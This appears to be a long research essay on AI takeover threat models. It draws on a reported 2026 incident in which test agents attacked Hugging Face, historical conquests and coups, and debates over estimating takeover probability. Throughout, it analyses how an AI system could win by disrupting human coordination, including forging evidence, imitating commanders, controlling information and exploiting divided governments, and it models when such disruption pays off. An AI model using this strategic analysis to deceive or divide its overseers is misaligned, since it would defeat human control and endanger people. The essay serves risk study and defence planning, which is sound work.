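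The delays in May and June therefore had more to do with how people judged the danger than with their ability to respond. OpenAI's staff could probably have stopped the tests on 27 June within hours, as they did on 19 July. An openly hostile act would make the danger much harder to misjudge, and a fast takeover has to become open at some point. The response time after that might be closer to the five and a half hours than to the 22 days.

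Each incident should also make the next response quicker. OpenAI is setting rules for which behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to pause activity or isolate systems. It also ran its product monitoring, which was not active during the tests, on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. An AI system planning a takeover would therefore be worse off if other systems misbehaved first, because people would learn from those incidents.

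The response to a real takeover could also be slower, for two reasons. First, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took few precautions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and every failure could leave a trace. A more careful system would leave fewer traces. Second, the evidence might be more scattered. In July, two companies each held half of it and took days to combine it. A takeover might hit hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries at once, and the one with the decisive clue might not recognise it.

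Hugging Face's response is the best evidence that people can sometimes act quickly enough to matter. It ended the break-in within days, without knowing who the attacker was or waiting for anyone else to agree. But this protected only Hugging Face. The agents went on attacking OpenAI's systems for another six days, and nobody could stop them at their source without knowing whose they were. If an AI system attacked thousands of organisations in this way, the quickest might drive it out while it established itself in the slowest.

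If attribution again took nine days, an AI system would not need to delay it to complete a two-day attack. Human slowness would not be enough for a three-month attack unless people kept underestimating the signs, as they did in May and June. If the AI system needed ten days of confusion, it would have to cause only one extra day.

### Whether coordinated people would have a remedy

Even if governments agreed immediately on what was happening, they would still need an effective way to respond. OpenAI could end its incident because it controlled the computers running the agents. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing now in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack.

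Vermeer's three drastic measures are meant for a system that has spread around the world, which is close to the impossible end of the range. He doubts each measure for different reasons, and some of those reasons would remain even if governments cooperated.

Detonating nuclear weapons in space might damage electronics over a wide area, but nobody can know how much without trying it. Ordinary buildings would provide some protection, and large data centres might provide more. Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations. Even if every government agreed to them, the detonations would damage the power and communications that people needed to keep fighting, which would leave people worse off if the AI system recovered first.

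Cooperation would help more with shutting down the Internet. The network has no central switch, and many of the companies that carry its traffic are outside the United States, so one government could not simply order them to stop. Vermeer thinks it might be more practical to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its core are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But people need that directory much more than a capable AI system would.

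Physically disconnecting the network's main junctions would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Even then, some traffic would probably still get through by other routes. The shutdown would only contain the AI system, so people would still have to remove it from the computers it occupied and organise that work without the Internet.

Vermeer considers specialised AI tools more promising, although nobody has built one for this purpose. A program that hunted the rogue system could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only the computing power it could steal. However, the hunting program might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too.

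The measures could also interfere with one another. Vermeer suggests using the AI tools first, then shutting down the Internet, and detonating nuclear weapons only as a last resort. In any other order, people might disconnect the networks that the hunting program needed, or destroy its computers.

Vermeer concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis could make other responses possible, including many local and national ones carried out together. The players in Robot Insurgency had similar ideas for a counterattack. They first considered isolating a single infected data centre and only later considered electromagnetic weapons.

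People are least likely to agree that they face an emergency early on, when local measures can still work. On 27 June, OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping one set of tests and fixing the flaws its agents were using. If the agents had copied their models to computers elsewhere before 19 July, shutting down OpenAI's machines would not have been enough, and other companies and perhaps governments would have had to help find the copies.

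## What conquests and coups show about speed and division

None of the agents in the incidents of 2026 was trying to take power, but many small groups in history have tried. In the European conquests of the early sixteenth century and in military coups, a few people beat opponents who, acting together, could have crushed them.

### A small force against an empire

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only modest advantages in technology and strategy. He later explained that he was answering a claim he had heard from Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. As he summarizes it, the claim is that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, an AI system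 would have to start with the resources of a country like China, or its power would have to grow much faster than everyone else's for a while. Explosive self-improvement by AI in one place could produce such growth, but people who make the claim think this progress would more probably happen in many places at once.

Kokotajlo offers three counterexamples. The least familiar is Afonso de Albuquerque, who led Portugal's campaign to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean.

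| Conqueror | Own force | Time taken | Local allies | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Aztec empire | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 at the end | April 1519 to the final assault in May 1521 | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Took the emperor hostage in his own palace |
| Pizarro, Inca empire | 168 soldiers | Seized the emperor soon after arriving in 1532, but won full control only in 1572 | Some Inca generals, then a puppet ruler | Ambushed the emperor after promising peace |
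| Afonso, Indian Ocean ports | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | 1506 to 1513 | Local forces that fought and guarded ports for him | No comparable ambush |

Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he took these figures from Wikipedia. He has since read three history books and says they support his account, though he is judging his own argument. Even by his dates, the conquests took years, far longer than a fast AI takeover would take.

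The conquest of Mexico also came close to failing. While Cortés held the emperor in Tenochtitlan, an island capital of more than 200,000 people, he had to march to the coast and defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. When he returned, the city rose against him, and he escaped with heavy losses. He took the city the following year with an army that was only about 1 percent Spanish.

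Kokotajlo thinks technology contributed to the conquests but was not enough by itself. Steel and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs, but the Spanish could still be killed, and Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. Some readers think he underrates the technology, especially horses, since European infantry took centuries to learn to stop a cavalry charge.

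Kokotajlo guesses that the other advantage was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders and misjudged what they would dare to do. AI systems lack this advantage, since none has ever conquered anything, while people have fought many wars. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might make up for the missing experience, but the conquests can't show whether it would.

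### Why the defenders' combined strength did not save them

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk by Kokotajlo from the same year, describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by defeating rivals and becoming the leader everyone expects everyone else to follow. Each victory brings new allies for the next fight. Suppose a force of 500 doubles with every victory because some of the losers join it. After eight victories it has 128,000 soldiers, although it was never much stronger than its next opponent.

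Kokotajlo puts the army defending Tenochtitlan at 80,000 to 300,000, and by the final assault Cortés's coalition was about as large. So Cortés needed great power to take the city, but he got it by recruiting people from the region he was conquering.

This works only if the opponents don't unite early. If the peoples of Mexico had joined forces against Cortés when he landed, his 500 men would almost certainly have lost. Kokotajlo's examples are good evidence that a conqueror doesn't need to begin with more power than everyone else. But they are poor evidence that a small attacker can ignore coordination among its opponents, because all three conquerors faced opponents who fought separately or changed sides.

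Most of these divisions existed before the invaders arrived. Many of the Aztecs' subjects resented their rule, and the people of the city of Tlaxcala were already thinking about rebelling. The Inca emperor had just defeated his brother in a civil war. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, says that local peoples were also looking for allies, often against the strongest power nearby. If so, the Tlaxcalans may have seen Cortés as a useful ally in their own war.

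The invaders created other divisions themselves, mostly among the people in command. Pizarro concealed his intentions until the ambush, then disrupted the Inca response by capturing the emperor. Nearby Inca forces held back, probably in part to protect the emperor's life, and Pizarro could give orders through him for months. In Bengal in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company similarly conspired with the commander of the ruler's army, who changed sides with much of it during the Battle of Plassey.

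Cortés gained his largest advantage from existing quarrels. An AI system might likewise need to create very little division, although the one in Clymer's story forges evidence to start a war. Governments could protect themselves only by settling their quarrels or by agreeing beforehand not to accept an AI system's help against each other.

Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that the conquerors won while fighting among themselves, and he infers that rival AI systems might also win despite fighting each other. But the Spanish who came to arrest Cortés joined his army after he defeated them, so the conflict strengthened him. It is unclear whether conflicts between AI systems would also strengthen the winner.

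### Whether disease explains the American cases

Critics answer that smallpox and other European diseases were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Smallpox seems to have reached the Incas overland before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and two of his surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro found on arrival.

Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and that it struck his native allies as well. He also argues that the gap in strength was too large for disease to close. An empire with 10,000 times the invaders' strength would still have 1,000 times their strength after disease removed 90 percent of it. One critic objected that a society that loses 90 percent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power to act falls by much more than 90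 percent.

The critic argues that disease helped the Spanish by leaving large numbers of people unable to act together, which an AI system would aim to do through information control. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He suspects that disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the invaders could exploit, and he thinks chaos is common enough even without disease. He once limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading more history.

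His other reply is that Afonso succeeded without plague or civil war, against states that had gunpowder. This shows that a small force can win many battles against larger ones without disease. But Afonso wanted ports and did not try to subdue whole empires. He had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he could concentrate his soldiers against one city at a time. Afonso's success is therefore much weaker evidence that a small force could take over an entire well-ordered society.

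Japan may be a better guide to what such a society can do. A commenter on the essay points out that Japan faced Western powers in the 1850s with a technological gap that was probably no smaller, and it modernised quickly without being conquered. The commenter suggests that the Japanese were not so far behind in experience. They also had years to adapt, which a fast takeover would not allow.

### Luttwak on speed

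Coups are closer in length to a fast takeover. In *Coup d'État* (1968, revised edition 2016), the strategist Edward Luttwak says plotters' priorities are to move as fast as possible once they are in the open and to neutralise the opposition both before and immediately after they strike.

Delay is dangerous for the plotters for two reasons. Many officers and politicians will wait to see who is winning, but they may take sides if the struggle drags on. Delay also gives loyal troops time to assemble and reach the capital. In the timing model, the plotters are trying to finish before the government completes the decision and action stages.

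Luttwak argues that plotters must interrupt the government's communications as well as move fast, so that it cannot summon the forces it still controls. He gives the example of the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who rose against the Bolsheviks in July 1918. They arrested the head of the secret police and seized Moscow's telegraph office, but left the telephone service alone. While they sent telegrams around Russia asking for political support, Lenin telephoned for troops, who quickly crushed the revolt. Luttwak attributes the revolt's failure partly to the plotters' neglect of the telephone service.

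Speed makes a human plot harder to keep secret. To act everywhere at once, plotters need many people, most of whom they have to recruit from the state's own forces. Recruits have to agree on who does what and who gets which job afterwards, and any of these conversations might reach an informer. A coup that is openly hostile for only a few hours may therefore be at risk of discovery for much longer. An AI system that could copy itself would need to recruit fewer people.

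Many rulers keep their military and security forces separate so that no commander can seize power alone, but forces discouraged from talking to one another fight badly together. South Korea merged three security organisations in October 1977 to respond better to North Korean commando raids. Two years later, after the president's assassination, the general in charge of the merged command used it to take over the country. A single emergency command against AI would similarly speed up a response, but it would also give an AI system one especially valuable target.

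### Singh on making success look inevitable

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh calls a coup a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him defining this as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Singh rejects the views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, or a kind of election won by the side with more support.

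A small calculation shows how this can override an officer's own views. Suppose an officer prefers the government. He values being on the winning side at 10 if the government wins and at 6 if the coup wins, and being on the losing side at −20 in either case. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, he does better by joining it when

6p − 20(1 − p) > 10(1 − p) − 20p

which is true when p is above about 54 percent. An officer who dislikes the coup will therefore join it once he thinks it is slightly more likely than not to win. Because other officers reason in the same way, a belief that the coup will win can make it win.

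Plotters therefore benefit from convincing officers that almost everyone has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Seizing the main broadcaster helps because everyone hears the same announcement and knows that others have heard it. Announcing that the coup has succeeded matters more than justifying it.

Singh analysed coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours talking with people who had taken part in ten attempts in Ghana. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, report that his data contain 471 attempts, of which 238, or about half, succeeded. Their own data run to 2017 and separate plotters by position:

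| Plotters | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officers within the political elite | 191 | 76.4 percent |
| Officers outside it, mostly of middle and lower rank | 286 | 29 percent |

Middle-ranking officers command the units that do the fighting, but coups from outside the elite succeed much less often than coups from within it. This fits Singh's view that other officers' expectations matter more than firepower, since officers will more readily believe a general who says that the army is behind him. The evidence is not decisive, however, because senior officers also know more about the government's plans, have the authority to order troops away, and may have fewer loyal superiors to defeat.

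A success rate of one half also does not mean that an AI system would have an even chance. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues from a theoretical model that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters accept, and is weak evidence of how vulnerable governments are. An AI system might accept much worse odds or wait for much better ones.

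### When people can still talk to one another

The failed Soviet coup of 1991 shows that expectations can outweigh force. According to Singh's account, summarised in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the plotters had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the coup was falling apart, partly by spreading false information. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off their attack on parliament.

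In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had taken power. President Erdoğan remained free and spoke to the country by video call from an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the plotters had failed to shut down CNN Türk until after Erdoğan had appeared on it. The plotters' own statement was not very believable because it was anonymous and read by a newscaster.

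Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer hope to silence the other side. Luttwak likewise writes in his 2016 preface that seizing "the radio station" now gains little, although in a later chapter he still treats control of the main media as the plotters' most important weapon. An AI system might be able to block or imitate far more channels than a group of officers could. But it would have to block or imitate nearly all of them, since one believable message from the right person may be enough to rally the defence.

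Orbach also criticises Singh's evidence. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studied closely were in Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, leaving out important earlier cases. One was in Tokyo in February 1936, when more than a thousand soldiers occupied the city centre. The army's leaders were divided until the emperor ordered them to suppress the revolt. After that, nobody important could support the rebels. Singh might reply that every officer learned from the order what the others would do. Orbach argues that the order had this effect only because officers already regarded the emperor's authority as divine.

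Singh also gives speed an important role. In a 2014 article for Good Authority, a political science site, he writes that coups are usually over before civilians can mobilise, and that public opinion has no effect on whether they succeed. Turkey is an exception, but the pattern suggests that a fast attack can succeed before millions of people can coordinate against it. Plotters still have to deal with the few thousand people who command troops and can respond within hours, and they do so by dividing or misleading them.

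Coups therefore support the view that an attacker has to disrupt coordination, with speed as one way to do it. If all the officers who opposed a typical coup knew at once that the others did too, the plotters would be badly outnumbered and would probably lose however fast they moved. The American conquests support the same view, except that much of the disruption existed before the conquerors arrived. Afonso's campaign most supports an explanation based on superior force, though he also relied on local allies and on enemies who fought him separately.

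### Where the comparison fails

Coups succeed by capturing a political centre that other people already obey. Luttwak argues that a coup in Lebanon would fail because the country has no such centre. The plotters might take parts of Beirut, but each of the country's religious communities has its own armed forces and would seize power in its own region. The world is more like Lebanon than a country with a single political centre. An AI system that captured one government by surprise would still have to deal with the others, which would by then be on alert.

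People on both sides of a coup also expect to live in the same country afterwards, so they avoid destroying it, and the losers usually surrender or flee. An AI system might not care about the damage, and people who thought it would kill them would have no reason to surrender. The officer in the calculation above joins the winners because he expects to be safe with them. If he expected to die on either side, he would have no reason to switch. An AI system that wanted human allies would therefore have to offer them terms they believed or hide that it was in charge. Kokotajlo imagines the second, in which people with AI advisers defeat those without them, until the advisers are the real rulers.

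The largest difference is that conquerors and plotters needed human followers. Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without the Tlaxcalans, and the Soviet plotters gave up because they doubted their soldiers. As long as an AI system depends on people to make chips and run power stations, it has a similar weakness, and these cases are some of the best evidence that it would need to keep people divided. A system with enough reliable machines of its own would not have to persuade anyone to fight for it. People could still defeat it by uniting if they had the means, but no past conquest or coup shows how well they would do against an army that cannot change sides.

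## Whether added details make a takeover scenario less probable

Critics of detailed takeover stories argue that each extra step, such as a forged invasion plan or an imitated commander, makes a story less probable. On this view, an account in which an AI system disrupts the human response and then takes over should persuade us less than a plain prediction of takeover. The conquest of Tenochtitlan illustrates the argument. Cortés seized the city's emperor, won over the force that came to arrest him, lost the city and returned with a huge army of allies to take it. The fall of the city to some European force was much more likely than that particular sequence, which nobody in 1518 could sensibly have predicted.

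### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

A scenario that includes both a takeover and successful information control cannot be more probable than a takeover with or without information control, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which a takeover happens. The two probabilities are equal only if every takeover involves successful information control.

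People often break this rule without noticing. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events. Both events cannot happen unless the suspension does, yet the estimate for both was more than three times as high.

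No forecaster saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But at least one group was wrong, because the first question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland. The experiment cannot show whether the first estimate was too low or the second too high. Reading about Poland may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group had overlooked. A takeover story could likewise correct a reader's underestimate or create an overestimate.

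Explanations seem especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman had students rank the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by probability. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to keep the employee from talking to the police, 50 percent did, although he might have had many other motives. Takeover stories contain many explanations like this. Clymer's system starts a war because it would rather not face intact armed forces, and giving that reason makes the war seem more likely.

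Yudkowsky recommends in *Burdensome Details* that readers ask how anyone knows each detail of such a story. He imagines a story in which China rejects an arms control agreement and a war fought with nanotechnology follows, and he asks how the storyteller knows that it will be China. We could ask the same about the war between the United States and China in Clymer's story. Yudkowsky also warns that evidence for one part of a story is not evidence for the rest. For example, proof that AI can imitate a commander's voice would support one step of Clymer's story but would be little evidence that two governments would go to war over a forged plan.

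Lists can also mislead people, even when they add no conditions. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judge an event more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen, and less probable when it spells out the alternatives. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as "death from an accident", but the longer description tends to sound more likely. A reader who sees a list of routes to takeover will probably give a higher estimate than one who sees a list of ways to stop it.

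The effect is not perfectly regular. Support theory implies that people's estimates for an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. We therefore can't apply a standard discount to correct for how someone described a takeover.

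### One story and all the routes

The conjunction rule limits the probability of the story. It does not limit the probability of a takeover by any route, which is

P(takeover) = P(takeover with successful disruption) + P(takeover without it)

The following figures are invented. An AI system that leaves responders alone has a 0.3 chance of taking over. If it tries to disrupt their response, it has a 0.4 chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds, its chance of taking over is 0.6. The specific scenario in which it disrupts the response and takes over therefore has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

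The 0.24 figure leaves out takeovers that succeed even though the disruption failed, so the fact that it is lower than 0.3 doesn't show that trying to disrupt the response makes a takeover less likely. The probability of those omitted takeovers depends on whether people notice the attempt.

| | Failed attempt goes unnoticed | Failed attempt exposes the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption works and takeover follows | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
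| Chance of takeover after a failed attempt | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Disruption fails but takeover follows | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Takeover by either route | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The exact story has the same probability in both columns, yet trying to disrupt the response helps the AI system in the first and hurts it in the second. To find where the benefit ends, let x be the chance of takeover after a failed attempt:

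0.24 + 0.6x = 0.3

x = 0.1

The attempt therefore helps as long as failure leaves the system with more than a 10 percent chance. If failure leaves it with only a 5 percent chance, the attempt has to work more than about 45 percent of the time to help.

A system that judged these chances correctly would interfere with human coordination only when it expected to gain, so having the option could not make a takeover less likely. A system that overrated its own forgeries might interfere when doing so hurt its chances. This would help the people trying to stop it, much as fake endorsements exposed the agent in AISI's test.

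More detail would make the story less probable without changing the overall chance of takeover. If a tenth of the takeovers with successful disruption involved a forged invasion plan, a story about such a plan would have a probability of 0.024, but the overall chance would still be 0.42 or 0.27.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Some writers split the argument into steps so that readers can see which steps they disagree with. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the risk that an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, will happen by 2070. It gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

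| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
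| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and warned against giving it much weight. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Multiplying the premises' probabilities also gives a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

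The estimate is also out of date. If progress since 2021 had established the first two premises, his figures for the other four would give about 10 percent.

None of the six premises requires the AI system to deceive or divide the people responding. Carlsmith mentions sowing confusion and mistrust as only one of many things that might help a system gain power, along with money, computing power and weapons. Evidence that forged war plans rarely work would make the fifth premise slightly less likely at most. The premises also cover slow and largely peaceful takeovers. By the conjunction rule, a fast takeover that meets all six has a probability of at most 5 percent on his original figures, and probably less.

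### Whether multiplying stages understates the risk

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces estimates that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a middling probability. Multiplying n steps at about 50 percent each gives about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, so six steps give about 1.6 percent and three give about 12.5 percent. Soares finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate falls between the two.

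Carlsmith had included a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also comes to about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to keep his figures consistent. Soares's own estimates did change with the number of premises, from 77 percent with three to 69 percent with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

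Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, lists three parts of Yudkowsky's description. People don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones have happened, they forget other ways of reaching the outcome, and they give every step a middling probability. In a well-known example, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the presidential nomination into stages. Each stage that Trump passed was evidence that he was a strong candidate, so he became more likely to pass the next.

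The first of these errors can make a large difference. If a story has four independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, all four happen about 6 percent of the time. But suppose half of the AI systems someone might build are capable enough to manage each step 95 percent of the time, and the other half only 5 percent of the time. Each step taken alone still has a 50 percent chance, but all four happen about 41 percent of the time.

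Some steps in Clymer's story probably depend on the same abilities. A system that can forge intelligence well enough to deceive two great powers can probably imitate a naval commander too. Other steps, such as the president's reluctance to admit a mistake to voters, depend more on people and less on the system's ability. A capable planner could also try something else when a step failed, which would make a takeover more likely, though not by the route Clymer describes.

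In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepts that the steps of an argument may be correlated but says that some predictions require many separate things to happen. His example is a forecast that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The right way to judge that forecast is to multiply the probabilities of its parts. He also doubts that the difficulty of building safe AI is closely related to how well society responds to the problem, so we may learn little about one from the other.

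Harms returns to the dispute in his reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated the risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. The estimate multiplies the chances of things going wrong at five stages, which are 90, 30, 30, 40 and 80 percent. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had taken the earlier stages into account each time. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

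Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes sound, but he thinks this estimate makes all three errors. He shows that dividing a risk into stages can also exaggerate it. For example, if we give each year of the next century a harmless-looking 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of disaster over the century is 63 percent.

The blogger thinks the human response matters more than whether a superintelligent system could physically defeat humanity. He gives a 60 percent chance that people would shut down dangerous AI after a near miss, and only a 20 percent chance that a superintelligent system could not win. If AI systems could confuse people enough to halve the 60 percent, his estimate of the total risk would rise from 2.6 to 4.5 percent. Disruption would then add considerably to the risk, but some risk would remain without it.

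### Soares's disjunctive argument

Soares also argues, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), that human survival, not catastrophe, is the outcome that requires many things to happen. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. A leading developer would need a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers would need to foresee every fatal problem early enough to solve it. Managers would have to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent.

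If human survival required ten independent things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival would be about 11 percent. Soares accepts that this kind of calculation exaggerates the danger, because a society competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. A very good technical solution might also make up for poor cooperation between governments. He is still pessimistic because he thinks people have shown little competence so far, and he cites the American response to COVID-19.

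This argument has less to do with disruption than its title may suggest, because the items on Soares's list are ways for people to fail to make AI safe, not ways for a misaligned system to take over. As titotal pointed out in a comment, Soares doesn't state as a premise that such a system would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is so limited that an early AGI should be able to far surpass it. This supports the missing premise but leaves open whether the system would win through speed, weapons or a divided opposition.

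A disjunctive case for takeover would need a list of routes, and those routes would not be independent if they shared a requirement. Suppose a sudden strike, a hidden base that grows too strong to attack, and a war between rival governments each have a 20 percent chance of success. If they were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 49 percent. But all three require preparations that people fail to notice. If the chance of staying hidden is 25 percent, and each route then works 80 percent of the time, each still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 25 percent.

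Correlation therefore makes a long chain of steps more likely to succeed, but it makes it less likely that at least one of several alternatives will work. Anyone who defends Clymer's story by arguing that its steps depend on the same abilities should also expect many of the other routes to fail together if the system lacks those abilities.

### The steps in a takeover by speed alone

The claim that an AI system would win before anyone could respond fits in one sentence but has several requirements. Carlsmith warns that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how many assumptions it depends on. A sudden strike needs secret preparations, a weapon that works at full scale the first time, and a way for the system to manage without people afterwards. If these had probabilities of 80, 75 and 50 percent, each assuming the ones before it, their product would be the 0.3 in the earlier example.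 The strike seemed simpler than the disruption story in that example only because its steps were not listed.

Counting steps does not show which view is more likely either. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on a sequence of colours appearing in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so cannot be more likely to appear. But a longer sequence can be more likely than a shorter one that it does not contain. Six rolls of this die all come up green 8.8 percent of the time, while four rolls all come up red only 1.2 percent of the time.

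A takeover scenario that involves disruption is not necessarily less probable than a sudden strike just because it has more steps, since neither scenario contains the other. Five steps at 80 percent each have a combined probability of 33 percent, more than a single step at 20 percent. To compare the two views, we need evidence about how hard the steps are, such as whether a system could deceive two governments or run power stations without people.

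### When the objection succeeds

The objection is sound when someone claims that disruption is necessary. In the invented example, the system could then take over only by disrupting the response, so the total would fall to 0.24, the probability of the exact story. The total could not exceed 0.4, the chance that disruption works, however powerful the system was otherwise. People who hold this view should lower their estimate of the risk whenever they learn that deceiving or dividing governments is harder than they thought.

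The objection that added details make a takeover less probable does not apply when disruption is optional or the story is only an illustration. The AI in Clymer's story expects to win without starting a war, and Clymer does not offer the story as a prediction. Showing that the forged invasion plan would fail would rule out only one version of one route to takeover. A reader of *Burdensome Details* commented that detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen", and compared them to *Frankenstein*, which makes a general danger vivid through events that will never happen exactly as written. This defence is reasonable only if the storyteller can say what would count as "something like this". Otherwise, no failed detail could be evidence against the claim.

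The difference also affects how much people would gain from better defences against disruption. Suppose those defences cut the chance that disruption works from 40 to 20 percent, and the AI system tries it anyway.

| Role of disruption | Chance of takeover before | Chance of takeover after |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 24 percent | 12 percent |
| Optional, and failure goes unnoticed | 42 percent | 36 percent |
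| Optional, and failure exposes the AI system | 27 percent | 16 percent |

If disruption is necessary for takeover, halving its chance of success halves the risk. If disruption is optional and a failed attempt goes unnoticed, halving that chance removes only a seventh of the risk, and even perfect defences would leave a 30 percent chance of takeover. The large drop in the last row occurs only if the system fails to foresee that a failed attempt would expose it. A system that foresaw this would not try to disrupt the responders, with or without the improved defences, and would keep its 30 percent chance.
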